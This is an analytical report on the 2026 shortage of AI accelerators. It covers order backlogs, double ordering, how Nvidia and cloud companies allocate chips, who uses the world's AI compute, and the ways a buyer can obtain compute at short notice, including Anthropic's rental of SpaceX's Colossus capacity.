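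CoreWeave's $132.5 billion order backlog is the amount its customers have promised to spend, not the amount of demand it can't meet. Suppose a customer has been renting machines for $1 billion a year on one-year contracts and then signs for five years. The supplier's backlog rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, but the customer uses no more compute. Customers moved to longer contracts throughout the 2026 shortage, so backlogs would have risen quickly even if customers' plans for each year hadn't changed. Late deliveries also raise backlogs, because the money stays in the backlog until the supplier earns it.

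Sales are firmer evidence, because the customer has taken delivery. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. But Nvidia helps some customers buy its chips. 中财网 reports that it has committed up to $118 billion in guarantees to support cloud companies. A neocloud with such a guarantee can buy chips before it has found anyone to rent them, and the sale then reflects Nvidia's confidence as much as demand for compute.

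The most convincing evidence of scarcity is behaviour that costs money. Anthropic limited paying customers' use of its products and spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on expensive short-term compute. It would have done neither if it could have got enough compute at ordinary prices. But this evidence mostly dates from before the November falls, so it doesn't establish how scarce accelerators are now.

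### Buyers who order twice

The extra orders behind the bullwhip effect can make a shortage look much worse than it is. If four companies each need 30 racks and the only supplier can make 100, dividing them in proportion to orders gives each company 25. A company that orders 60 instead gets 40, and the other three get 20 each. If those three then order 60 as well, everybody gets 25 again, but the supplier now has orders for 240 racks when the companies need only 120.

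The real shortfall is 20 racks, but the orders make it look like 140. If the supplier raises its output to 120 racks, all four companies have what they need and cancel their remaining orders, which halves the order book at once. If the supplier had built factory space for 240 racks, half of it would now be empty.

Buyers can get the same result by placing a full order with each of two suppliers and cancelling the slower one. Duplication can also happen without anyone exaggerating. When two neoclouds compete to serve the same developer, each may tell Nvidia how many chips it will need if it wins, so Nvidia hears about the same demand twice.

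During the internet boom, the networking equipment maker Cisco received more orders than it could fill, and some customers had ordered the same equipment elsewhere. Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory in 2001 after demand fell. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) warns of over-ordering in AI too and argues that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment.

Contract terms discourage double ordering. IREN's recent contracts require customers to prepay 45–55% of the cost of the GPUs, and few companies would prepay that much on a duplicate order. Take-or-pay commitments have the same effect. Double ordering is therefore most likely in forecasts, reservations without deposits and letters of intent. It is least likely in the large contracts that Anthropic has signed, although those may still prove too large if demand falls short.

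No public data show how many orders are duplicates. Some buyers evidently have more servers than they need. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, in The Information, cites brokers who described AI start-ups quietly trying to rent out servers. These start-ups may have overestimated their growth, but duplicate orders would also leave buyers with spare machines. Buyers renting out spare H100s helped to end the first shortage.

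### Nvidia's gap and the case for a glut

Nvidia made the strongest case for continued scarcity on its August 2026 earnings call. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's revenue doubling in the next financial year, which runs to January 2028. The company expected growth of about 70%, because its suppliers couldn't meet all of that demand.

Martin notes that analysts on average expected Nvidia's revenue to be $411 billion for the current year. If demand were double that amount, it would reach $822 billion, while 70% growth in supply would provide $699 billion, so customers would go without roughly $123 billion of equipment. Martin describes the gap more cautiously as over $100 billion. Even with a $123 billion gap, Nvidia would be supplying 85% of the demand it sees. The gap would disappear if about 15% of the forecast purchases turned out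 to be duplicates or overly optimistic.

Nvidia has reason to take forecasts seriously, since it has promised its own suppliers $390 billion and will lose money if demand falls short. But it also gains when customers fear a shortage and order early. Kress repeated on 1 December that demand exceeded supply even after the new export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026) reports that by then Nvidia expected revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028. The higher figure is good for Nvidia and probably for buyers too, because it suggests that suppliers have found more parts, though higher prices could explain some of the increase.

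The case for a glut starts with the forecast growth in chip shipments. In June, JPMorgan estimated that companies would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. The forecast covers the whole industry, including the Google chips that Nvidia's figures leave out, so a buyer who can't get enough Nvidia GPUs may find an alternative. But it doesn't contradict Nvidia, because shipments would grow by 43% in 2027 after 61% in 2026, and buyers could still be short if their needs grew faster than that. The forecast also counts small and large chips equally.

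Running those 23.3 million chips would take about 23 gigawatts of IT power, even if each needed only a kilowatt, including its share of the server. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers had 15.7 gigawatts in late November 2026. Many smaller sites exist and new ones will open, but connecting that much equipment in a year would be very hard. 中财网 reports that some investors worry chip supply will exceed what data centres can install. Chips would then pile up in warehouses and become cheap, while ready-to-use compute stayed scarce. A buyer with no data centre of its own, like the laboratory, would benefit little from the glut.

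The export rule works faster because it affects machines that are already installed. Chinese AI companies can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips, so some had rented them in data centres in Southeast Asia. In mid-November the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close this route. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the department's first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Data centre owners who lose Chinese tenants have to find others, and chips that would have gone to Asia may go to American data centres instead.

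The 300 megawatts that SemiAnalysis attributes to the rule is only about 2% of the capacity at Epoch AI's 99 sites. It can still move prices, because most of that capacity is under long contracts or used by its owner, and rents depend on the small part available to rent. The effect should also happen only once. The rule removes some buyers without adding any chips, and if demand elsewhere keeps growing, new tenants will rent the machines. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in November, but if the rule caused it, the surplus could clear quickly.

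Whether it does depends on demand, and the latest figures are mixed. Paid use of large AI models, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), rose 79% between October and November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The average price per token fell 39%, so customers' spending rose only 8%, after rising 40% the month before. The need for accelerators probably grew by more than 8%, because each token takes computing work whatever its price, but by much less than 79%, because part of the price fall must come from customers switching to smaller models that need less computing.

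Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, argues that this makes lasting profits unlikely soon, because developers pay more for compute and earn less from its output. Parekh's figures allow a rough check. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48% and Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. To keep the same ratio of sales to rent, a developer would have to get about 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour. That is a large increase for three months, though new models have sometimes brought improvements of that size. Developers with long contracts also don't pay the current rent on most of their machines.

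Phillips cites more worrying evidence from Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who said that the businesses using AI most were also slowing their spending the most. If those businesses can do the same work with cheaper models, developers will eventually have less money for compute, however many tokens they sell.

SemiAnalysis forecast in late November that worldwide spending on AI accelerators will fall 28% in 2028, to $758 billion, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026). That implies spending of about $1.05 trillion in 2027. Several of the substrate lines that Nvidia has paid for are also due to reach full output in 2028. If both forecasts are right, the new lines will be ready just as their customers start to buy less. Total compute would still grow, because buyers would add $758 billion worth of accelerators while most of the older ones kept running.

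On this evidence, renting a few thousand accelerators with a few months' notice should get easier during 2027. Large, ready-to-use clusters will probably stay scarce for longer, because they need chips, buildings and power together and the biggest developers want them too. Forecasts for 2028 deserve little confidence, because in October 2025 most of the market expected H100 rents to keep falling, and they rose 38% in the next five months.

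### Which signs to watch

Some of the signs below come from prices and others from the terms suppliers can demand. Terms may change first, because a neocloud struggling to find customers can ask for a smaller prepayment without publicly cutting its price.

| Indicator | Late 2026 | Sign that scarcity is ending |
|---|---|---|
| Contract rents for one chip and contract length | B300 and GB300 down 10% in November | Falls for several months, for large clusters too |
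| Extra cost of a short contract | About $40 million per megawatt-year for months, $10–19 million for five years | Short contracts cost little more than long ones |
| Notice needed for a large cluster | 20,000 GB300s available from February 2027 | Several suppliers offer as many within weeks |
| Prepayments | 45–55% of GPU cost at IREN | Suppliers accept much less |
| Memory prices | Nvidia expects further rises in 2027 | Contract prices fall |
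| Nvidia's orders | Demand still above supply, according to Kress | Customers cancel or postpone deliveries |
| Developers' spending on short-term compute | $5.0 billion at Anthropic in the third quarter | Spending falls while revenue keeps growing |

The November figures only partly meet the first test, because they cover one month and Musk says large clusters are still getting more expensive. The 20,000 GB300s are a stronger sign that the shortage is easing. In the spring, buyers had already booked everything due to open in the next four or five months, but in December a buyer could get a cluster of that size in two or three months.

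Rental prices for older chips can fall while compute is still scarce. H100s and H200s should become cheaper to rent as Nvidia delivers more of its Vera Rubin systems in 2027, because the new systems will do the same work for less money. The rental price of the newest chips, and how many of them a buyer can get without a long contract, will be a better guide to scarcity.

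## When there is not enough, who is served first?

The big suppliers rarely auction scarce accelerators. They set a price, take more orders than they can fill at once, and then choose which customers to supply first. This choice, called allocation, depends on much more than what a buyer offers, so paying more may not get the laboratory its 24,000 chips.

Suppliers want customers who will come back. Suppose a chip maker has promised 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each to a company that buys the same number every quarter, and another buyer with a one-off need offers 30% more. Selling to the new buyer would bring in an extra $90 million, but the regular customer was going to spend $3.3 billion over the following 11 quarters. If the maker keeps 75% of its revenue after production costs, as Nvidia did in its latest quarter, it ends up worse off once that customer moves 4% of those purchases to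 a competitor. It might not notice the loss until the shortage ends, because until then it can sell every chip anyway.

Suppliers also consider whether a customer has somewhere to put the chips and can borrow the money to pay for them. And they don't want to depend on too few buyers. Google and Amazon buy many of Nvidia's chips but also design competing ones.

### Nvidia's rule

Nvidia fills orders roughly as they arrive, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. The company first works with customers to forecast what they will need, but a forecast doesn't reserve supply, so they still have to place a purchase order. If a customer's data centre isn't ready, Nvidia may supply another customer first. Huang called selling to the highest bidder "a bad business practice" and said Nvidia never does it. The company keeps to the price it has quoted even if demand soars,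 so that customers can depend on it.

Under this rule, the laboratory could order on the first day and still lose its place, because its site would have no power until month 33. Huang made the same point in Berlin in October, according to the analyst Nick Patience, saying that Nvidia ships the compute somewhere else if a site is delayed. Patience found this interesting "from a sovereignty point of view". A cloud company with ten sites can send its chips to another site, but a country with only one project could see its chips go abroad if that project is late.

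The rule also leaves Nvidia a lot of discretion, because order dates alone don't determine how many chips each large customer should get in a quarter when all of them have orders waiting. According to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, Huang has always watched closely how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud companies, which suggests that it doesn't simply fill orders by date.

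Fortune (2024) pointed out during the first shortage that customers who suspect favouritism may order more than they need or turn to AMD. In remarks carried by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, Huang said that customers get far less than they want, and that he is open about supply so that none suspects Nvidia of giving it less than its share.

Outsiders can't check whether Nvidia follows its rule, because it doesn't publish the dates of its orders. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, warns that Huang was promoting his company's interests and has been an unreliable narrator. Huang has since endorsed a priority unrelated to order dates, telling US senators in December that American companies should get each new generation of chips "first and most", according to IANS's *Huang says US should keep newest AI chips first* (2026). Even without a law requiring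 this, a laboratory outside the United States might wait longer.

### What critics and regulators have alleged

In 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that buyers feared Nvidia would deliver late if it learned they were talking to competitors. Ross was competing for those buyers, and a supplier with a year-long backlog can deliver late without meaning to punish anyone. But a customer can't tell whether a late delivery is a punishment, so the fear alone may discourage it from trying another chip.

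Nvidia has told investors that competition regulators in places including the European Union, Britain, China and South Korea have asked about its allocation of supply and its investments in AI developers. In 2024, France's competition authority said it was concerned about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's software and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Bloomberg reported the same year that US officials were looking into whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from others. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit". None of these inquiries or concerns amounted to a finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

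A newer allegation is that Nvidia made the shortage look worse than it was. *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's products had become too expensive even for some major cloud companies, just as Nvidia was about to receive an "avalanche" of wafers and memory. Huang reportedly responded by financing more small cloud companies to buy the extra chips. Some commentators concluded that Nvidia had kept its chips artificially scarce.

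The financing is well documented, but the conclusion is doubtful. A company trying to keep its product scarce would be unlikely to prepay suppliers billions of dollars to make more of it. Tangermann also repeats a claim by the critic Ed Zitron that about half of the chips Nvidia has sold are sitting in warehouses. Some delay is normal when sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that 20–40% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running, because installation takes a quarter or two. Zitron's figure is above that range, but not far above it.

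### How Nvidia's money affects who can buy

Customers need money as well as a place in the queue, and Nvidia increasingly helps them pay too. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for buyers beyond the tech giants. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that Nvidia held talks about supporting the neocloud Firmus when it failed to list its shares.

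Loan guarantees are one form of this help. Nvidia must repay the loan if the borrower can't, so lenders will finance companies they would otherwise refuse. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans to stay selective about offering them. The largest guarantee, at $105 billion, supports a campus in Ohio for OpenAI. The $118 billion total probably includes it, which would leave about $13 billion for all other customers.

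OpenAI promised in return that the campus would use only Nvidia equipment, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that the guarantee applies only once the financing, land, power and equipment purchases are under way. The laboratory had no site or lender, so it would not have qualified.

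Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia doesn't pick winners, and that when it invests in one AI developer it tries to invest in them all. But he also said that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help, and that Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are. When Patel asked how both could be true, Huang replied that a company first needs a business plan, expertise and the desire to succeed, and Nvidia then helps it get started. Nvidia still has to judge which plans are good enough, so in practice it does choose which companies to help, even if it chooses many.

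Early investment can affect a developer's choice of chips for years. Huang said Nvidia had not realised that Anthropic needed a large investor at the start, and that Anthropic therefore had "to go to somebody else". Anthropic went to Google and Amazon and still uses large numbers of their chips.

In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argued that Nvidia's Jensen Huang supports neoclouds to create a "multipolar world" in which no small group of customers dominates. Nvidia's sales are consistent with this. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, while AI clouds, industry and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier (secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026)). The second group's share of these sales rose from about 31% to 44% in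 a year.

Nvidia has spread out the ownership of its chips more than their use, so small users don't necessarily get 44% of them. CoreWeave is one of the buyers in that 44%, and most of its revenue comes from Microsoft and OpenAI.

### How cloud companies divide their capacity

A cloud company has to choose between its own AI products and its customers. In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that new capacity goes first to the company's own Copilot products, then to its research and product teams, and that its cloud business, Azure, gets what remains. Azure's revenue had grown 39% in the latest quarter, and Hood said it would have grown by more than 40% if Azure had received all the new GPUs.

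Google splits its machine-learning compute more evenly. It expected just over half to go to its cloud business in 2026, after about half in 2025. Some of the cloud share runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, so outsiders get less than the figure suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind's research and models used about 46% of Google's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, with a range of 32–67%. Google is now so short of compute that it has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, a competitor, for $920 million a month starting in October 2026.

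A few large customers can take much of what remains. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. If so, Anthropic alone was using about 58% of the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had installed.

When a contract ends, the existing customer usually has the advantage. Its data and software are already on the machines, and it can keep working without a break. If it leaves, the supplier may lose a month's rent while it wipes the machines, tests them and sets them up for someone else. A new customer signing for one year would have to pay about 9% more than the existing one to match the income from a renewal. On a five-year contract the difference is less than 2%, so a new customer that can commit for longer has a better chance of replacing the existing one.

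Few H100s became available from expiring contracts in early 2026 because tenants were renewing. SpaceX's H200s became available later in the year only because Anthropic gave them up.

### How developers ration their own users

Developers have the same problem inside their own companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described dividing GPUs among its teams as "pain and suffering". Even Nvidia's researchers were short of GPUs in April.

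Customers compete with these teams for the same machines, and developers manage customer demand mainly with rate limits, which cap how much each customer can use in a given period. Anthropic gives its subscribers a five-hour allowance and a weekly one. In late March 2026 it made the five-hour allowance run out faster on weekday mornings, US Pacific time, when demand was highest. The weekly allowance stayed the same, so subscribers could do as much work as before by moving some of it to the evening. Shifting work this way helps because a developer needs enough accelerators for its busiest hour, and many of them are used less at night.

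Some companies protect existing customers by turning away new ones. In April 2026 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stopped accepting new subscribers to several individual plans for its Copilot coding assistant.

Developers also sell priority. The same month, Google introduced two classes of service for software that uses its Gemini models. Flex costs half the standard price, but Google may delay or refuse requests at busy times. Priority costs more than the standard price, and Google serves those requests first. A hospital could use Priority when a doctor is waiting and Flex to sort old records overnight. Price matters more here than in allocating chips, perhaps because a developer can reorder requests in a fraction of a second, while a chip maker would have to break a promise to one large customer to serve another sooner.

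### Who uses the world's AI compute

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column below compares its central estimates with the 16 million H100-equivalents it estimates were running worldwide, assuming chips take about three months to install. The figure for SpaceX's AI unit is a later revision, up slightly from 615,000.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world total |
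|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI unit | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

The five developers together account for about 38%. If installation takes two quarters, only about 12 million were running, and their share rises to around half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that these developers probably used less than half. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

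The rest was also in use. Smaller developers used some of it, as did companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other accelerators were used to generate video, support research in biology and robotics, or select the posts and advertisements people see. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business rather than generative AI. Much of this compute belongs to the companies that supply the leading developers. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two thirds of the world's AI compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

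These figures are a year old, and the leaders have been growing faster than everyone else. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The illustration is not a forecast, and growth at that rate would require enormous spending. But if it continued for even two years, small buyers would be competing for a much smaller share of the total.

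### Start-ups, universities and public bodies

A start-up with enough money can still get a large cluster. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month. At the price Google pays SpaceX, that would rent about 18,000 GPUs, three quarters of what Reflection wanted. Very few start-ups can spend $1.8 billion a year. Most buy access to another developer's model instead, so they don't have to find accelerators but are subject to that developer's rate limits.

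Universities were short of compute before the 2026 shortage began. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. About two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to H100s, which had then been on sale for around two years. The sample was small, but its results are consistent with Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, which found that industry developed nearly 90% of the notable AI models released in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Companies also have more data and pay higher salaries, so compute can't explain all of industry's lead.

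Public bodies have a further difficulty because they often want to keep sensitive data on their own premises. Businesses with this requirement faced the 8-to-12-month wait that Martin reports, and they couldn't avoid the wait by renting from a cloud company. A health service or defence ministry might have the same problem.

SiliconANGLE advises business customers to sign multi-year contracts for a named quantity and to agree in advance which older chip or other region they would accept if their first choice runs short. It argues that certainty is worth more than a small discount when supply is tight. A university can follow the advice about older chips quite easily. Signing a multi-year contract is harder, because a grant may last three years and many government departments get their money one year at a time. These buyers may be able to pay this year's bill but unable to commit to the five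 years a supplier wants.

### Is allocation by contract fair or efficient?

The case for this system is that long contracts pay for new supply. They let neoclouds borrow to build clusters, and the resulting orders give Nvidia a reason to finance new factories. If suppliers had to hold part of every new cluster for later customers, lenders would see more risk and might finance less construction. The laboratory would then have a better claim to machines, but there would be fewer of them. Nvidia's readiness rule has a similar advantage, since a chip sent to a finished building can be used months earlier than one sent to a site that still needs a transformer.

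This argument is much stronger for new clusters than for old ones. When a tenant renews its contract for three-year-old H100s, the supplier has usually earned back much of their cost, and the renewal finances little new capacity. The tenant keeps its place mainly because it was there first. Reserving some of that capacity for newcomers would discourage investment less than reserving part of a cluster not yet built.

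SpaceX can build for the short-term market before customers sign contracts, because it has other businesses and can raise money more easily than a neocloud. Most suppliers can't take that risk, so long contracts will probably remain the usual way to finance a cluster.

The case against giving priority to buyers who can pay for compute years ahead is that getting compute makes it easier to get more. A developer with a large cluster can train a better model, earn more from it and use the revenue to sign the next contract. Suppliers strengthen this effect when they invest in their largest customers. The ability to pay years ahead is also a poor measure of public value. A university team testing whether a new model is dangerous may earn nothing from its work, however useful it is.

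The leading companies have not kept newcomers out entirely, though. Elon Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and its successor now runs the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI in compute at the end of 2025 but may have caught up since. A company can overtake the leaders if investors will give it tens of billions of dollars, so the system protects large buyers as a group better than it protects any one of them.

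## What can a buyer get at short notice?

A buyer that can't sign a five-year contract can still get accelerators by renting whatever machines are available, booking a short fixed period, taking over part of another customer's cluster, waiting for contracts to expire or paying a tenant to leave. The quickest routes supply a few hundred chips, or perhaps a couple of thousand. A buyer that wants tens of thousands within weeks needs an owner willing to hand over most of a data centre, as SpaceX did for Anthropic in May 2026.

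| Route | Typical size | Delay | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Eight to a few hundred chips | Minutes, if any are free | Advertised H100 prices were 29% above actual deals in October 2026 |
| Preemptible rental | Eight to a few hundred chips | Minutes, if any are free | Normally a discount, but $14 an hour for a B200 in early 2026 |
| Short fixed booking | Up to 512 chips per booking at Amazon | Days to eight weeks | Just under $5 an hour for an H200 in January 2026, paid in advance |
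| Private contract for three to six months | Hundreds to thousands of chips | Weeks to months | Two to four times the five-year price |
| Subletting | Dozens to thousands of chips | Days to weeks | Negotiated |
| Outbidding at contract roll-off | Whatever expires | Months | About 9% above the tenant's rent on a one-year contract, or more if the tenant fights back |
| Buying out a tenant | Up to the tenant's whole cluster | Weeks | The tenant's lost income, as well as the rent |

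Many of these deals are private, so most of the sizes and delays are rough estimates.

### Renting or booking what is free

Suppliers often rent on demand only the machines left over after filling their longer contracts. SemiAnalysis names two exceptions, Runpod and Lambda, which keep considerable capacity for short rentals. Trying them as well as the hyperscalers improves a buyer's chances, but in early 2026 the buyer would probably still have found no machines available. Some of the largest neoclouds had even stopped renting out single machines, which usually hold eight chips.

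Preemptible machines suit work that can stop and restart. Amazon gives two minutes' warning before it takes a machine back, and Google gives 30 seconds. A job that reads thousands of separate documents loses little, because another machine can redo the unfinished ones. Training is harder because all the machines work in step. If each machine has a 1% chance of being taken back in any hour, a job on 100 machines has a 63% chance of losing at least one in that hour, and each loss halts the job until it restarts from a saved copy. The laboratory's 24,000 accelerators would fill 3,000 eight-chip machines, and at that rate it would lose one about every two minutes.

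A short fixed booking, which Amazon sells as a Capacity Block, removes this risk. The customer chooses a start date up to eight weeks ahead and a length of between one day and six months, then pays the whole price in advance. One block can hold 64 machines, or 512 GPUs. In early 2026 Amazon let a customer hold up to 256 machines across several blocks on the same day, or 2,048 GPUs, which is less than a tenth of what the laboratory wanted. Amazon adjusts the price to demand, and in January 2026 it raised the price by about 15%, to $39.80 an hour for a machine with eight H200s.

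Google has a similar calendar for booking machines. It also offers a queue, in which a job waits until enough machines are free at the same time, then runs for up to seven days. A university team with a flexible deadline could use the queue, but a health ministry in an emergency would not know when its job would start.

### Taking over part of someone else's cluster

A tenant with more machines than it needs can sublet some of them. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis compared this to renting out an apartment during the Monaco Grand Prix. The subtenant gets machines that already work and may be able to rent them for as little as a few weeks, which a neocloud would rarely allow.

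A tenant that sublets its cluster usually needs its supplier's permission, and it can sublet only for the time left on its own contract. If it runs short of compute, it will want the machines back. The buyer also depends on two companies when something breaks, because the tenant controls the cluster but the supplier repairs it. Assembling 24,000 accelerators this way would take dozens of subleases in different places, so subletting works best for a buyer that needs a few hundred chips.

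### Waiting for contracts to expire

A larger buyer might wait for other customers' contracts to end. Suppose a market has 1,000,000 rented accelerators on three-year contracts, spread evenly over the 36 months. About 27,800 come up for renewal each month. The time needed to collect a given number is

wait in months = accelerators needed ÷ (accelerators expiring each month × share not renewed)

The table applies this to a buyer that needs 50,000.

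| Share of tenants renewing | Accelerators free each month | Wait for 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,800 | 18 months |
| 75% | 6,900 | 7 months |
| 50% | 13,900 | Under 4 months |

The renewal rate matters because the buyer can get only the accelerators that current tenants don't renew. If renewals fall from 90% to 50%, five times as many accelerators become available in a market of the same size. Renewals were high in early 2026, and SemiAnalysis found some tenants extending H100 contracts to 2028.

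The calculation is too favorable to the buyer in two ways. It assumes that the buyer wins every accelerator that comes free, even though others are looking too. It also assumes that 50,000 accelerators are equally useful wherever they are. If the buyer needs them all before it can begin, it has to rent the first batches and leave them idle. At a 90% renewal rate and a rent of $5 an hour, it would spend about $1.55 billion on idle machines before the last batch arrived.

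Growth makes the wait longer still. If customers sign twice as many contracts each year as the year before, only about 143,000 of the 1,000,000 are in their third year, so about 11,900 expire each month over the next year. With 90% renewing, the buyer would need just over two years to collect its 50,000.

The buyer can try to shorten the wait by outbidding tenants. In the evenly spread market, about 83,300 accelerators come up for renewal in three months, and 8,300 of them would be free anyway. To reach 50,000, the buyer must outbid tenants for another 41,700, more than half of those they would have renewed. The tenants can raise their own offers, and many would have to, because their customers' services run on those machines.

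### Paying a tenant to leave early

A buyer that can't wait for a contract to expire can offer to buy the tenant out. The tenant would want at least the revenue it gives up. Dylan Patel put Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million a year per megawatt, so a developer earning that much would lose $625 million by giving up 50 megawatts for three months. If the buyer paid it that amount, the developer could cover its usual rent from the payment. The same capacity would cost about $500 million at the price of CoreWeave's short contracts, so a buyout might cost only 25% more.

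The tenant would probably ask for more than that, because customers it turned away might never come back. A company using its accelerators for experiments has less revenue to lose, so it might accept a lower offer. The buyer should therefore look first for tenants that can postpone their work.

Companies that use their own machines may also consider leasing them out. In July 2026 Anthropic was in talks with Meta about a lease worth $10 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). Meta's AI laboratory needs compute too, but Meta can compare the rent with what its own projects would earn with the same machines.

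### How Anthropic got 220,000 GPUs within a month

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the largest known purchase of compute at short notice. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports Dario Amodei saying that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at a rate of 80-fold a year in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for tenfold. That means they tripled in the quarter, while the company had planned for an increase of about 80%. Elon Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before he agreed to supply it, the article notes.

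Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic's 6 May announcement that it would have access to all of Colossus 1 "within the month". Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June. The full process took longer than those 26 days, because the companies must have negotiated before the announcement, but opening a new data centre would have taken far longer.

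Two weeks later, Anthropic added newer chips at Colossus 2. Tom Brown, one of its founders, said in a post that it would scale up on GB200s there throughout June (quoted in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*). The two sites together gave Anthropic about 325,000 GPUs.

SpaceX charged a lower fee in May and June while it handed over the machines. At the full rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic was paying more than twice as much per GPU-hour as an H100 cost on a one-year contract in March. Part of the difference was for newer chips, so only the rest was a premium for speed.

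The contract was due to run through May 2029, but it allowed exit on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic had therefore committed to about six months, or at most $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline value. Musk called it a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." According to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, his reason was that SpaceX might need the compute back.

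The companies changed these terms between June and October. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that the monthly payment would rise to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. The earliest date either side could give notice also moved from about August 2026 to early 2027, which gave Anthropic more certainty as it came to depend more on the machines.

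### Why SpaceX had capacity to spare

SpaceX had built Colossus 1 for its own Grok models, but the site no longer suited them. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the connections to its other data centres. The site contained H100s, H200s and about 30,000 GB200s, and in training the faster chips must wait for the slower ones at each step.

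Anthropic could use the same machines to serve customers. Tom's Hardware points out that inference doesn't require all the chips to stay in step, so a mixture of chips does less harm. The cluster was therefore worth much more to Anthropic than to its owner, which made the deal unusually easy. A buyer that wanted to train one large model would have had the same trouble as SpaceX.

SpaceX also rented out part of Colossus 2, where it trains its newest models, and the mixture of chips can't explain that. Saleem, in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs*, describes a $6.3 billion agreement to rent GB300s there to Reflection AI from July, and doubts that SpaceX still intends to compete seriously with OpenAI and Anthropic. A simpler explanation is that SpaceX was building faster than its own models needed and wanted the money. Parekh says the rent from Anthropic and Google made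 its public share sale in June possible.

The table compares the wait for this capacity with the wait under two other contracts. It counts from the date each deal became public.

| Customer | Capacity | Deal public | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 | 6 May 2026 | About 1 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | GB200s at Colossus 2 | 20 May 2026 | During June 2026 |
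| Google | About 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX | Early June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Anthropic | 401-megawatt site leased from TeraWulf in Kentucky | July 2026 | Late 2027 to early 2028 |

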